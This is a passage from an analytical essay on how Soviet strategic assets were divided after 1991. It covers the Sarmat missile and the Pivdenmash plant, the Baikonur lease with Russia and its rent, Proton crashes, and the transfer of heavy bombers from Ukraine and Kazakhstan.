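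Sarmat had flown successfully only once when Russia's space chief announced in September 2023 that it was on combat duty. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested the last version of the SS-18 successfully 20 times before deploying it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) dates the Sarmat failure at Plesetsk to November 2024, but satellite images had already shown the crater that September.

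RUSI's *Russia's having problems with its newest ICBM* (2025) directly links Sarmat's problems to the loss of Dnipro, and Makeyev's inexperience supports that link. Starchak puts more weight on money and sanctions. The state space company Roscosmos was deep in debt, and the maker of Sarmat's engines had outdated machines, Western equipment that nobody would service and too few qualified staff. Ukrainian skill alone also doesn't explain the earlier missiles' success. Lair notes that the first test of the last SS-18 version, in 1986, failed in the same way as the Plesetsk launch, when the engine did not ignite and the missile fell back into its silo. The Soviet designers then had the money and the production line to keep testing until it worked. The loss of Pivdenne is therefore a good explanation for why an inexperienced bureau got the job, but a weaker one for why that bureau has tested so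 little.

By late 2026 Russia may have put a Sarmat missile in a silo. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, of images taken on 6 June at the Uzhur base in Siberia. They show a loading vehicle with its platform raised and empty, and a crane of a kind Russian crews have used to install warheads. The missile is not visible. Images from 22 October show new activity at the Dombarovsky base, near Yasny, which could mean that another test has taken place or is planned. Russia has previously deployed ICBMs after three successful flights, but only two are confirmed for Sarmat.

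Putin promised to have the first regiment on duty by the end of the year. Lair guessed in the spring that he would miss the date. The full plan is for 46 missiles, and Russia has to keep some of the old ones until they arrive. nonproliferation.eu's *Launches updates* (2026) describes the new missile mainly as a way to preserve an ability Russia already had. On that view, Russia has spent some fifteen years working to replace missiles that the Soviet Union could order from Dnipro.

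### The engines in North Korean missiles

Governments trying to stop the spread of missiles worried about poor factories with rare skills. NTI describes Ukraine's factories as "vulnerable targets for countries of proliferation concern". In 2011 Ukraine's security service caught two North Koreans seeking secret missile documents from Pivdenne, and a court later sentenced each of them to eight years in prison. After Russia annexed Crimea, Tymchuk also asked whether Ukraine should keep observing the export limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, given how Russia had treated its own promises, but Ukraine remained a member.

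The most serious allegation came in August 2017, shortly after North Korea flew two new long-range missiles, the Hwasong-12 and the Hwasong-14, following a run of failures with an earlier type. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the IISS, argued that the new engine was too good, and had appeared too suddenly, to be North Korea's own work. From photographs and the missiles' performance, he concluded that it was a modified RD-250, a Soviet engine, and that North Korea had probably obtained it on the black market in Russia or Ukraine. *The New York Times* reported his findings the same day and pointed to Pivdenmash as the likely source.

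Energomash designed the RD-250 engine near Moscow, and the Dnipro factory built it for the SS-9 missile and later for Tsyklon space rockets. Ukraine's government and the plant denied supplying the engine to North Korea. The Ukrainian space agency said that production had ended in 2001 and that the rockets with these engines had gone to Russia, where some engines might remain. American intelligence officials doubted that North Korea needed to import engines, because they believed it could make them. Elleman did not accuse the Ukrainian government, and thought a small group of workers could have stolen engines from storage in Russia or Ukraine.

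The resemblance is good evidence that the design is Soviet in origin, but it reveals little about where the engines or drawings came from, or when. The RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine has one, so even with a stolen engine, engineers would have had to rework the design. The collapse of Pivdenmash's income in 2015 gave its workers a motive, but no public evidence traces an engine from Dnipro to North Korea.

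### The factory in the war

Russia first fired its new Oreshnik missile in combat on 21 November 2024, at the Pivdenmash plant. The Irish Times reports that the missile did relatively little damage because its warheads contained no explosives. The newspaper suggests that Russia chose the plant as a symbol, since it is the one Ukrainian arms factory that ordinary Russians would recognize.

Ordinary drones and missiles have probably damaged the plant more than the Oreshnik did. Viktor Yarovoi, who has worked there since 1969, told the newspaper in December 2025 that half of one building had been without a roof for a year and a half, so that damage predates the Oreshnik strike. He said people at the plant ask why they should rebuild what Russia will bomb again. On 17 November 2026 Life.ru, a state-funded Russian news site, reported another strike on the factory, apparently with ballistic missiles.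 It described a video of the explosion but gave no details of the damage, and it illustrated the story with an AI-generated picture.

Pivdenmash is now thought to employ a few thousand people. Its main known military project is a short-range ballistic missile, the Sapsan, also called Hrim-2 or Grom in its export version. The government will not say who builds it, but The Kyiv Independent points out that no other Ukrainian factory could plausibly do so.

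Ukraine could have had the Sapsan missile much earlier. President Viktor Yushchenko announced the project in 2005. According to NTI (2011), the defense ministry reportedly gave 25 million hryvnias (about $5 million at the time) to a version of it in 2008, but serial production would have needed two billion more. The ministry suspended the project in June 2013 for lack of money, nine months before Russia took Crimea. Petriv's *Ukraine Begins Serial Production of 1KR1 Sapsan Ballistic Missile System* reports that the ministry signed its first purchase contract with Pivdenne in August 2022, six months into the full-scale war.

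In May 2025 a Sapsan ballistic missile hit a Russian military target nearly 300 kilometers away. The missile carries a 480-kilogram warhead, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Sapsan ballistic missile to enter serial production following successful combat testing*. In August Russia's security service, the FSB, said that strikes in the Dnipropetrovsk and Sumy regions had destroyed the technical base for producing it (The Moscow Times, 2025). Both Dnipro and Pavlohrad are in the Dnipropetrovsk region. But in December a former defense procurement official announced that serial production had begun, and Zelensky confirmed that the missile was in use, so the FSB had at least exaggerated.

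Ukrainian claims also deserve some caution. News outlets reported the start of serial production in June 2025 and again in December. Herman Smetanin, the minister responsible for arms production, said ballistic missile output had grown eightfold in 2024, but nobody outside the government can check that figure. razomua.media's *“Sapsan” on Pause, FP-7 on Start* describes a program stalled in 2026 between isolated launches and mass production, partly because of conditions at Pivdenmash.

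A private Ukrainian company, Fire Point, may overtake Pivdenmash. Its FP-7 adapts the interceptor of a Soviet-designed air defense system into a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometers. The warhead weighs only 150 kilograms, less than a third of the Sapsan's, but the company had a video of successful tests by February 2026. Drone makers have grown even faster. Chaklun, a workshop in Dnipro, started in 2022 with five people and had well over a hundred by the end of 2025. Small workshops can move or scatter when Russia finds them, while Pivdenmash stands on a site that Russian planners have known since Soviet times. Pivdenmash's expertise and heavy machinery would still be very hard to replace. Michael Duitsman, a missile researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, considers its technology close to the state of the art. European countries other than France have little industry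 of this kind, and Ukrainian engineers hope to find their next large customer in Europe.

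## Baikonur: a launch site owned by Kazakhstan and rented by Russia

Baikonur, on the steppe of southern Kazakhstan, is the oldest space launch site in the world. The Soviet Union began building it in 1955 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from there on 4 October 1957. Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, took off from Baikonur on 12 April 1961. Like the missile factories in Ukraine, Baikonur went to the state whose land it stood on. But Kazakhstan could not run it alone, and since 1994 Russia has rented it for $115 million a year.

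The complex covers 6,717 square kilometers, according to *Baikonur*, a 2024 article by Keranen, a US Air Force officer. It is at Tyuratam, on the Syr Darya river. Soviet officials named it after a small town some 500 kilometers away to disguise its location, as Hosková explains in *The 1994 Baikonur Agreements in Operation* (1999). The staff lived beside the launch site in Leninsk, a closed town that was renamed Baikonur in 1995.

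### Why Russia could not replace it

In 1991 Russia had one space launch site of its own, Plesetsk, near the Arctic Circle. Plesetsk could not launch people and had no pad for the Proton, the heavy rocket that carried communications satellites and space station modules.

Plesetsk was also too far north for some of this work. Many communications satellites use geostationary orbit, in which a satellite keeps pace with the earth's rotation and stays over one spot on the equator. A rocket fired due east enters an orbit tilted to the equator by an angle equal to the latitude of the launch site. It must then burn fuel to remove the tilt, which is at least 46 degrees from Baikonur and 63 from Plesetsk. The earth's rotation also adds less speed to a rocket at Plesetsk, about 210 meters per second compared with 320 at Baikonur.

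The Moscow Times' *Russians, Kazakhs Set Space Base Lease* (October 1994) quoted a spokesman for the Russian space agency as saying, "At present there is no replacement for Baikonur." Five years later, Hosková still thought there was no replacement.

Kazakhstan needed Russia just as badly. Lyapunov (1994), in *The Legal Status of the Baikonur Cosmodrome*, a Russian legal commentary, notes that most of the Soviet space system was in Russia, including the organizations that ran Baikonur and the schools that trained its staff. Russia also provided more than 90 percent of the money for upkeep and operations. Lyapunov was arguing that only a large, economically developed state could run such a complex, a conclusion that suited Moscow. But Kazakhstan had itself agreed in 1992 to terms that left Russia paying nearly all the costs.

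### Ownership without control

Kazakhstan set up a space research agency on 11 September 1991, three months before it declared independence. On 30 December, at the Minsk meeting that created the joint command for nuclear weapons, nine CIS members agreed to explore space together and share the costs and profits, but Ukraine did not sign. A separate agreement placed Baikonur under the joint strategic forces. Neither agreement settled who owned the site.

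*The 'Tashkent Agreement' Concerning Arrangements for Maintaining and Using Space Infrastructure Facilities* (1992), which the republics signed on 15 May, settled who owned the Soviet space facilities. Its preamble recognizes that the CIS members built the space infrastructure together, but Article 1 makes each facility the property of the state where it stands. Russia signed, so Kazakhstan's ownership of Baikonur has rested on Russia's written consent almost since independence, whereas Ukraine never got a similar document for the warheads on its territory.

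The same article of the agreement limited Russia's losses by confirming that Russia owned Plesetsk, the mission control centers and the cosmonaut training center. It also allowed later agreements to give the joint strategic forces use of the buildings and ownership of the movable equipment.

Ten days later Russia and Kazakhstan signed a treaty on Baikonur itself. It repeated that the facilities on Kazakh territory belonged to Kazakhstan and gave the joint forces the right to use them. Kazakhstan would contribute no more to the running costs than 6 percent of what Russia spent. At least 15 percent of any commercial profit would go to housing and services at the site and in Leninsk.

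In 1993 Kazakhstan tried to turn ownership into control. Lyapunov lists its measures, most of which he says broke the agreements of the year before:

- customs checks on supplies for the launch site;
- special Kazakh troops to guard the town and the facilities;
- a unilateral review of whether the military installations were still needed;
- the transfer of facilities run by the Russian defense ministry to Kazakhstan's new aerospace agency.

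He writes that the result was dual power. Even after the first lease agreement, The Moscow Times found Kazakh counterintelligence guarding installations that Russians operated, and a Kazakh prosecutor's office working alongside a Russian police force in Leninsk.

Meanwhile, the site was falling into disrepair. A spokesman for Russia's Military Space Forces said that "nobody wanted to finance something that belonged to another country without any guarantees." In February 1994 soldiers in Leninsk rioted over their living conditions, and several people died. Kazakhstan could obstruct the Russians, but this did not bring it any money or maintain the buildings.

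### The plan to rent out part of the site

Sergey Sopov, the founder and first head of Kazakhstan's space agency, proposed renting Baikonur to Russia. Under his original plan, which Keranen recounts from a later interview with him, Russia would have rented only some of the launch complexes. Kazakhstan would have kept the others and invited Europeans and Americans to launch from them. The two governments also discussed having an international company run the whole site.

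Kazakhstan wanted to privatize Baikonur to earn more from satellite launches, according to The Moscow Times' *New Cosmodrome Set for Far East*. Russia insisted on military control and hoped for a 30-year lease, with payments linked to Kazakhstan's $1.3 billion debt to Moscow. The commander of the Russian space forces announced that a new launch site at Svobodny, a former missile base near the Chinese border, would be ready by 2000 and able to launch people. This was partly a bluff, as the deputy head of the Russian space agency called Svobodny "only a plan" for the distant future and said the government was doing everything it could to make Baikonur work.

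The Russian army had reason to worry, though. A Moscow newspaper reported that only a fifth of the Russian officers at Baikonur wanted to stay.

Russia eventually got the entire complex. Keranen attributes this to Russia's political dominance over the new states, which is surely part of the explanation. But Baikonur would also have been hard to divide. Its pads shared a power grid, water supply, railway, tracking network and town. The pads were built for Soviet rockets, so a European or American company would have had to rebuild one or buy a Russian or Ukrainian rocket.

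Kazakhstan gained a formal role in launches of foreign satellites. Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States were parties to the *Agreement on Technological Safeguards Associated with the Launch of the INMARSAT-3 Satellite* (1994), which aimed to prevent unauthorized transfers of American and Russian technology when a Proton rocket launched an American-built satellite from Baikonur.

### The agreement of March 1994 and the lease

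Yeltsin and Nazarbayev signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 March 1994 on the main principles of Russia's use of Baikonur. It set the rent and the term, classed the Russian troops there as formations "temporarily located" in Kazakhstan, and left the details to a lease. Before the lease was signed, Yeltsin's *Russian Presidential Edict No 2005* (1994), dated 24 October, ordered the Russian government to take over the complex. It also set aside a special contingent of 16,000 servicemen for civilian space work there. The space agency was to pay for the contingent, which would not count toward the official strength of the armed forces.

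The two governments signed the lease on 10 December, five days after Kazakhstan received its security assurances in Budapest. The table lists the lease's main terms. Its original length comes from a later Kazakh publication of the lease, and the other terms come from the President of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Lease Agreement for the Baikonur Complex* (1995).

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
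| Term (Article 4) | 20 years, then ten more unless either side gave six months' notice |
| Rent (Article 5) | $115 million a year in quarterly installments; part of it payable by offset; no taxes or other charges, even for water |
| Existing property (Article 6.1) | Everything there on 31 August 1991 belongs to Kazakhstan |
| New property (Article 6.1) | Belongs to whichever side paid for it |
| Upkeep (Articles 6.2 and 6.10) | Russia pays for repairs and for most of the town's costs |
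| Appointments (Articles 6.9 and 6.11) | Both presidents appoint the head of the town, on Russia's proposal; Russia's president appoints the site commander with Kazakhstan's agreement |
| Law (Article 6.12) | Russian law for Russian personnel and their families; separate rules for other cases |
| Damage (Article 8.4) | Russia alone is liable for damage from its own launches |
| Disputes (Article 9) | Negotiation and a joint commission; no outside court |
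| Early termination | No clause |

The property rule is more precise than any rule in the Vienna Convention. It sets a cutoff date and covers movable equipment as well as buildings, so nobody has to argue over whether a particular crane or fuel tank had a special connection with Kazakhstan. After that date, ownership depends on who paid, so Russia can own a new building on Kazakh land.

If Russia builds something new without Kazakhstan's consent, or makes an improvement that it cannot remove without damage, Kazakhstan gets it without paying when the lease ends. If Kazakhstan consented, Russia can claim the remaining value. Russia may also offer to buy parts of the complex, but the lease does not oblige Kazakhstan to sell.

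Under the lease, Russian law applies at Baikonur to Russian troops, civilian staff and their families, while Kazakhstan keeps a court and a prosecutor's office in the town to protect its own citizens' constitutional rights. This is narrower than the arrangement reported by the Moscow Times, in which the whole site and the town would be under Russian jurisdiction. In practice, Russia's powers over security and the town administration matter more than this division of jurisdiction. Russia controls who may enter, although most of the residents are now Kazakhs.

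The lease also lists 22 areas under the flight paths where rockets may drop their spent stages. They total about 41,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Switzerland and six times that of the complex. Separate agreements govern the use of this land, so Russia needs Kazakhstan's cooperation well outside the complex. The Tribune's *Kazakhstan ratified an agreement with Russia on cooperation* reports that Russia has since had to ask for a new drop area in the Kostanay region for northward Soyuz-2 launches.

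Kazakhstan promised not to hinder Russia's use of the site, directly or indirectly. It has the right to monitor the installations and to receive an annual launch plan, followed by five days' notice of each launch, but only plans for test launches of rockets need its agreement.

### What the rent is worth

The rent has never changed, because the lease does not link it to inflation or to Russia's income from launches. US consumer prices are about 2.2 times their 1994 level, and the calculation below uses that figure to estimate how much value the rent has lost.

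| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Total rent for 1994–2026 (33 years) | $3.8 billion |
| The same total in 1994 dollars | $2.7 billion |
| The 2026 rent in 1994 dollars | $52 million |
| Rent needed in 2026 to match the original value | $255 million |

If American inflation averages 2.5 percent from now on, the rent for 2050 will be worth about $28 million in 1994 dollars, a quarter of the original amount. Kazakhstan's economy has also grown, so the rent has fallen from about half a percent of its national income in 1994 to around 0.04 percent now.

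According to Karnozov, writing for FlightGlobal in 2004, Russia had to spend $50 million a year on Baikonur's infrastructure on top of the $115 million rent, for a total of $165 million. This was still a good price in the 1990s. The Moscow Times' *Space Agency to Keep Aloft With Commercial Launches* reported that the head of the Russian space agency expected 12 commercial Proton launches to earn $1 billion, or about $83 million each. Two such launches would have covered the site's annual cost. An agreement with the United States limited Russia to launching those 12 foreign satellites before 2000.

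Russia owed $3.8 billion in rent, but Kazakhstan did not necessarily receive all of it in cash, because the lease allows the two governments to settle part of the rent by offset. Russia planned from the beginning to use Kazakhstan's debts for this. The Moscow Times' *Baikonur Debt Plan* describes an agreement to write off some debt in exchange for rent. Unofficial estimates put the debt at $500 million, enough to cover a little over four years of rent, while Moscow claimed $1.3 billion during the negotiations, enough to cover eleven. Official figures were not public, so the size of the offset is uncertain.

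Jamestown Foundation's *Kazakhstan…*, evidently from 1999, states that Russia had never paid the rent. That summer, Kazakhstan's prime minister complained only that Russia had paid nothing since January. Both statements could be true if Russia had settled the earlier years by canceling debt. In that case, Kazakhstan benefited from the debt relief but received no new money from Baikonur for about five years.

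### Proton crashes and launch bans

On 5 July 1999 a Proton carrying a Russian communications satellite exploded soon after launch. Debris fell on the Karaganda region of central Kazakhstan, and a piece weighing about 200 kilograms landed in a village backyard, but nobody was hurt. Kazakhstan banned further launches and said it would not lift the ban until Russia paid part of $12 million in overdue rent. The $12 million figure is hard to reconcile with the prime minister's complaint, since a single quarterly installment was $28.75 million, but it may have been only the part payable in cash.

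Russia had a cargo ship waiting to take a navigation system to its aging space station, Mir, and warned that the station could fall to Earth without this flight. Within about ten days, Russia had agreed to pay the arrears and compensation, and Kazakhstan had lifted the ban for all rockets except the Proton. The cargo ship left four days late. On 30 July the two governments agreed that the crash had caused no major environmental damage and that they would study the Proton's effects together.

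Hosková concludes that the ban was probably illegal. The lease forbids Kazakhstan to hinder launches, and in her view late rent was a breach but not the kind of "material breach" that allows a state to suspend a treaty. She also considers a halt to the Russian space program out of proportion to the debt. Her argument about proportion is persuasive, but her argument about material breach is less so, because the rent was the main thing Kazakhstan got from the lease. The ban got Kazakhstan a promise of payment after a few days without launches, whereas the lease gave it no penalty for late rent and no court to appeal to.

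Proton crashes were made worse by the rocket's fuel, unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (heptyl in Russian), a highly toxic compound that can contaminate the ground for decades. According to Sopov, Kazakhstan's opposition to the Proton was a central issue in both the original lease talks and the renegotiation. But Russia needed Baikonur mainly for the Proton, so Kazakhstan could not get rid of the rocket without losing much of Russia's interest in the site.

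Protons crashed in Kazakhstan again in October 1999, September 2007 and July 2013. The 2013 rocket fell inside the complex about half a minute after liftoff, with hundreds of tons of propellant on board. In June 2006, an *Agreement on the procedure for cooperation in the event of accidents* had taken effect between the two governments, which until then had worked out a new procedure after each crash.

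Kazakhstan also tried to limit the number of launches. For 2013 it approved 12 Proton flights, but Russia wanted 17 and protested. The lease gives little support for such a quota, since Russia only has to submit its plans for ordinary launches. Kazakhstan had more leverage in practice, because Proton stages fell on its land and Russia could hardly keep launching for long if Kazakhstan openly opposed it.

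### The extension to 2050

In November 2000 Kazakhstan's prime minister, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to extend the lease by ten years (Energy Daily, *Kazakhstan To Extend Baikonur Lease 10 Years*, 2000). Putin and Nazarbayev agreed on a much longer extension, to 2050, when they met in Astana on 9 January 2004. According to The Moscow Times' *Cosmodrome Lease Extended Until 2050*, Kazakhstan had been asking for a higher rent or a share of the profits from commercial launches, but Russian officials had refused to pay more.

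Russia also threatened to leave. Karnozov reports that it proposed moving all military launches to Plesetsk and Svobodny from 2005, and some commercial ones to Plesetsk and to Kourou, the European launch site in French Guiana. This threat was more believable than the one in 1994, but it did not cover crewed flights, which could not launch from anywhere else. The rent stayed at $115 million.

Kazakhstan instead got a promise of a part in new projects. Under the 2004 agreement, whose text is in a law of the Republic of Kazakhstan (2010), the two countries would build a cleaner launch complex called Baiterek and gradually reduce the use of rockets with highly toxic fuel. It gave no date for the last such launch.

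*Russia To Remain On Baikonur Launching Site Until 2050* (2005) reports that Russia completed its ratification of the agreement in June 2005. Kazakhstan did not ratify it until 29 April 2010. Airport Technology quotes the head of Kazakhstan's space agency as saying that Russia at one point warned it would suspend work on Baiterek and other agreements because of the delay. The delay gave Kazakhstan less power than the warning suggests, because both states had applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it and the original lease ran until 2014.

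Either side can end the 2004 extension agreement on twelve months' notice, an unusual weakness in a deal lasting almost half a century. Until 2021, ending the agreement could have undone the extension, because the lease itself still had its original term of 20 years plus ten. In June 2021 Kazakhstan amended the lease to run until 2050, on otherwise unchanged terms, as The Tribune's *Kazakhstan extends Baikonur cosmodrome lease to Russia till 2050* reports. The lease now sets the date directly and has no exit clause, so a government that canceled the 2004 agreement would find it much harder to argue that the lease had ended too.

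### Vostochny

Svobodny opened in 1997 and launched only five satellites before it closed. Russia then built a much larger site in the same area, Vostochny, which had its first successful launch in April 2016. By 2019 it had cost at least $4.6 billion, enough to pay the rent at Baikonur for 40 years. Keranen partly blames the cost on corruption and on the incentives needed to attract specialists to a remote region.

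Vostochny makes little sense on cost alone, and at about 52 degrees north it is less well placed than Baikonur for geostationary launches. Russia built it to avoid depending on Kazakhstan for launches. The commander of the space forces had said in the 1990s that Russia's security could not depend on another country's policy, even a friendly one. Russia applied the same reasoning to the SS-18 missiles that Ukraine maintained, and in both cases a replacement took decades.

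Vostochny weakened Kazakhstan's position before the new site was finished. Under the 2004 agreement, Baiterek was to be a cleaner launch complex for Angara, a new heavy rocket that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen. In 2012 Russia decided to fly Angara from Vostochny instead. That left Kazakhstan with Proton, which uses toxic propellants, and a joint project that had no rocket. Military launches had meanwhile been moving to Plesetsk, as Russian officials had said in 1994 that they would.

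The important exception is human spaceflight. Vostochny has a pad for Soyuz rockets, but nobody has flown into space from it.

### Baiterek and Soyuz-5

After losing Angara, the partners turned to Ukraine's Zenit, which already had a pad at Baikonur's Site 45. Russia's annexation of Crimea ended that plan. They then chose the Soyuz-5, a new medium-weight Russian rocket that burns kerosene and could use the same site after the site was refitted. In 2018 Russia agreed to transfer responsibility for Site 45 to Kazakhstan.

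The transfer reversed the usual roles by making Kazakhstan responsible for a launch complex while Russia supplied the rocket. But owning the pad gave Kazakhstan little freedom, because it still had to prepare the site for that one rocket, and the rocket's builder determines what the pad can do. The original lease had much the same limit.

The next dispute was over money. Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine hit Roscosmos's suppliers and reduced the foreign demand that was supposed to pay for Soyuz-5. In March 2023 Kazakhstan seized Roscosmos assets at Baikonur over $29.7 million in overdue payments for Baiterek. Kazakhstan had stopped launches to collect a debt in 1999, but this narrower measure allowed them to continue. It was also easier to defend legally, because seizing a debtor's property is much more proportionate to the debt than closing a spaceport.

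Soyuz-5 was due to fly in December 2025 but was delayed. On 25 July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, told the Russian state news program Vesti that Russia had launched one under the Baiterek project. It was the first new rocket launched from the joint complex, 22 years after the agreement to build the site. The flight does not solve the commercial problem, because few Western companies will put a satellite on a Russian rocket while the sanctions last.

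### Baikonur in late 2026

On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz rocket lifted off from Site 31, carrying three people to the International Space Station. The launch damaged the pad, and a heavy service platform fell into the trench that carries away the exhaust. For the first time since 1961, Moscow had no way to send people into space, because Site 31 was Russia's only working pad for crewed flights. The pad Gagarin had used had been idle since 2019.

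The lease required Russia to pay for the repair. Cargo flights resumed in March 2026, and The Times of Central Asia's *Baikonur Cosmodrome* announced a crewed launch for 14 July. Another cargo ship, Progress MS-36, reached orbit from Baikonur on 24 November, according to *Baikonur Cosmodrome* from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. The accident raised doubts only about Russia's maintenance, and Kazakhstan does not seem to have used it to reopen the lease. But it showed how much Russia still depends on one old pad in another country, ten years after Vostochny opened.

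For other work, Russia depends on Baikonur much less than it did. More than 20 rockets took off from there in 2013 but only eight in 2024, so the rent per launch rose from about $5 million to more than $14 million. Aydyn Aimbetov, the head of the Baiterek joint venture, blames the decline on international logistics and politics, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported in September 2026. In August, Bakanov had announced a series of commercial launches by the end of the year, all from Vostochny, according to KazanFirst.

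Russia has begun to hand back parts of the site. Keranen writes that it has relinquished 234 facilities since 2022, but TASS, the source of the figure, wrote in its headline only that Russia had offered them. The lease lets Russia give up facilities it does not use if Kazakhstan agrees, and Kazakhstan has reason to be selective, because a Soviet-era building with no tenant is mostly an expense.

The returns and the falling number of launches have led to rumors that Russia will leave early. Bakanov denied them in July 2026, RFE/RL's Kazakh service reported. He said Russia had no plans to wind down any of its three launch sites and had extended the use of the Proton, with nine still to fly. Those nine rockets give Russia a reason to stay, but they also prolong the use of the toxic fuel Kazakhstan has opposed since the 1990s.

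These changes have reduced both sides' bargaining power. In 1999 a ban on launches threatened most of the Russian space program, but today it would mainly threaten flights to the space station. Russia can threaten to leave more credibly than it could in 1994, but the rent now matters far less to Kazakhstan. This may be why neither government has pushed hard to change the rent, though both have complained about it. When the station comes down, Russia will lose its strongest reason to launch crews from Baikonur, unless it sends them somewhere else from there.

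Kazakhstan is responding by looking for other customers. In September 2026 Aimbetov said that Kazakhstan and Russia were considering an international space center at Baikonur, open to foreign states and private companies, but he did not name any. The idea is close to what Sopov wanted in the 1990s, but the Russian reaction has changed. Bakanov told a Kremlin reporter that there was nothing wrong with the plan and that it would be right to open the site to other countries as launches there declined. He added that this would increase demand for Russian rockets, according to Life.ru.

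That last remark suggests a center where foreigners buy Russian launches, but Kazakhstan wants more than that. Sopov considers Russia's control of the town the biggest obstacle to foreign partners. The lease is another obstacle, because Russia can sublet a pad only with Kazakhstan's agreement, and Kazakhstan has already rented most of the site to Russia until 2050. Kazakhstan can invite a foreign company without Russia's agreement only to the parts that Russia has given back, and the company would still have to bring its people and equipment through a town where Russia guards the gates.

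## Bombers, the Black Sea Fleet and Soviet property abroad

The missile factories and the Baikonur launch site could not move, so each stayed with the state whose land it stood on. Bombers and warships could leave within hours, and Soviet embassies and bank accounts abroad were outside every successor's territory, so location was a poor guide to who would get them. Russia ended up with the bombers it wanted, about four-fifths of the Black Sea Fleet and nearly all the foreign property. Ukraine, the main rival claimant, received mostly relief from its debts in return.

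### Six crews and an oath

One night in February 1992, six crews flew their Su-24M bombers from a base in Ukraine to Russia. The Ukrainian government called this a hijacking and demanded the return of the aircraft and the crews, whom it meant to put on trial. Shaposhnikov, who commanded the former Soviet forces, refused, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Defections' to Russia Raise Ukrainian Ire*.

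The crews apparently left because Ukraine was demanding an oath of loyalty from the troops on its territory. Major General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded a bomber division, had taken the oath, and Ukrainian officials claimed that most of his men had too. Shaposhnikov replied that a commander's oath did not put strategic air forces under Ukrainian jurisdiction.

The CIS agreements of December 1991 placed strategic forces under joint command, but the governments disagreed about which units were strategic. Ukraine counted only those with nuclear weapons. The General Staff in Moscow also counted air, naval and army units whose task was to defend the whole of the former union. Its definition would have left Ukraine with much less to claim, because Ukraine had many such units as a result of its position on the Soviet Union's western border.

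The crews of the six Su-24Ms took the aircraft to the state they preferred. The heavy bombers at Uzyn and Pryluky stayed in Ukraine, and their units took the oath of allegiance to Ukraine later that year.

### The bombers in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan had 40 Tu-95MS bombers, large propeller-driven aircraft that carry cruise missiles, and Russia took back almost all of them in the early 1990s. *How Russia Stole Almost 40 Strategic Bombers from Kazakhstan and Got Away*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, calls this a theft. The EurAsian Times, whose account also relies on Ukrainian media, reports that Russia was short of bombers and looked for more in the other successor states.

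I am cautious about the word "theft". Kazakhstan had a reasonable claim to a share of Soviet military equipment, but it had also agreed to joint command of the strategic forces and promised to eliminate the nuclear weapons on its territory. It could not have relied on its bomber officers, who were mostly Slavic, to keep the aircraft there. Its government was also trying to stay on good terms with Moscow and had much less reason than Ukraine to keep bombers it couldn't operate.

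### Bombers that Ukraine could not maintain

Ukraine kept 19 Tu-160s, the newest and fastest Soviet heavy bombers, and 25 Tu-95MSs. A Russian air force commission inspected them in April 1995 and found that only four of each type could fly. NTI's *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning and Transfer Chronology* (2005), a collection of press reports, describes a Russian plan to fly the rest to Russia. Some spare parts were so scarce that mechanics would remove them from the first aircraft to arrive and send them back to Ukraine for the next group.

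The same chronology records a long haggle over the price. Its entries sometimes conflict, but the trend is clear.

| Date | On offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | The heavy bombers | Ukraine asked for $8 billion |
| March 1995 | The heavy bombers and some missiles | Ukraine had asked for $800 million; Russia offered $75 million |
| Spring 1995 | 44 bombers and 600 missiles | About $190 million of debt, in a preliminary deal |
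| November 1995 | 44 bombers | Spare parts and technical services |
| 1999 | 8 Tu-160s, 3 Tu-95MSs and about 580 missiles | $285 million of gas debt |

Neither 1995 deal went through. Russia first refused to complete the purchase until the two countries had divided the Black Sea Fleet, and by autumn it reportedly thought the aircraft had deteriorated too far. Ukraine could do little because it had no other serious buyer. In April 1999 Ukraine hoped to sell three Tu-160s for $20 million to an American company, Platforms International, which wanted to launch satellites from them. Russia objected that START required Ukraine to destroy its heavy bombers and did not allow this kind of conversion.

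With American funding, Ukraine cut up the first Tu-160 at Pryluky in November 1998 and planned to scrap nearly all the others by 2001. Five months later Russia became interested in the bombers again, and its Security Council decided to offer 11 military transport planes for 11 of them. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia at the time, which may explain the change of mind. Russia also had little time left to buy the bombers before Ukraine scrapped them.

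Ukraine wanted $75 million for each bomber and accepted $25 million, plus $10 million for all the missiles. The price per aircraft was still about six times that of spring 1995, though Russia was now buying only those in the best condition. The first two Tu-160s left on 5 November 1999 and the last bombers in February 2000.

Some later accounts give a much lower price. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Tu-160 bombers handed over by Ukraine in 1999* (2024) puts it at 275 million hryvnias, the Ukrainian currency, and converts this to about $6.6 million at the 2024 exchange rate. A price of $275 million is more credible, because it equals eleven bombers at $25 million each and is close to the $285 million total that Karnozov reported at the time. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia using bombers it received from Ukraine in 1999, RFE/RL reports* also gives $275 million and adds that this was a tenth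 of the equipment's real value. That may be a fair estimate of what the aircraft would have cost to build new, but nobody had offered Ukraine anything close to that amount.

Russia canceled debt owed by Naftohaz, the Ukrainian state gas company, which was then supposed to pay the defense ministry the same amount. By August 2001 Naftohaz had paid $170 million of about $270 million, and the ministry was threatening to take it to arbitration.

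### Counting what was left

Ukraine scrapped its last heavy bomber at Uzyn on 17 May 2001. The final figures in the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Eliminates Last of Its Strategic Bombers* match the original number of aircraft once five more Tu-95MSs are added. Russia owned these five and had sent them to a repair plant at Bila Tserkva in 1992 and 1993.

| | Tu-160 | Tu-95MS |
|---|---|---|
| In Ukraine's inheritance | 19 | 25 |
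| Russian aircraft at the repair plant | 0 | 5 |
| Transferred to Russia | 8 | 3 |
| Scrapped, converted or put in a museum | 11 | 27 |

Nobody disputed that Russia owned the five aircraft at Bila Tserkva. But Russia had not paid the $14 million repair bill, so Ukraine impounded them. In 2000, Ukraine decided to scrap them despite protests from the Russian defense ministry.

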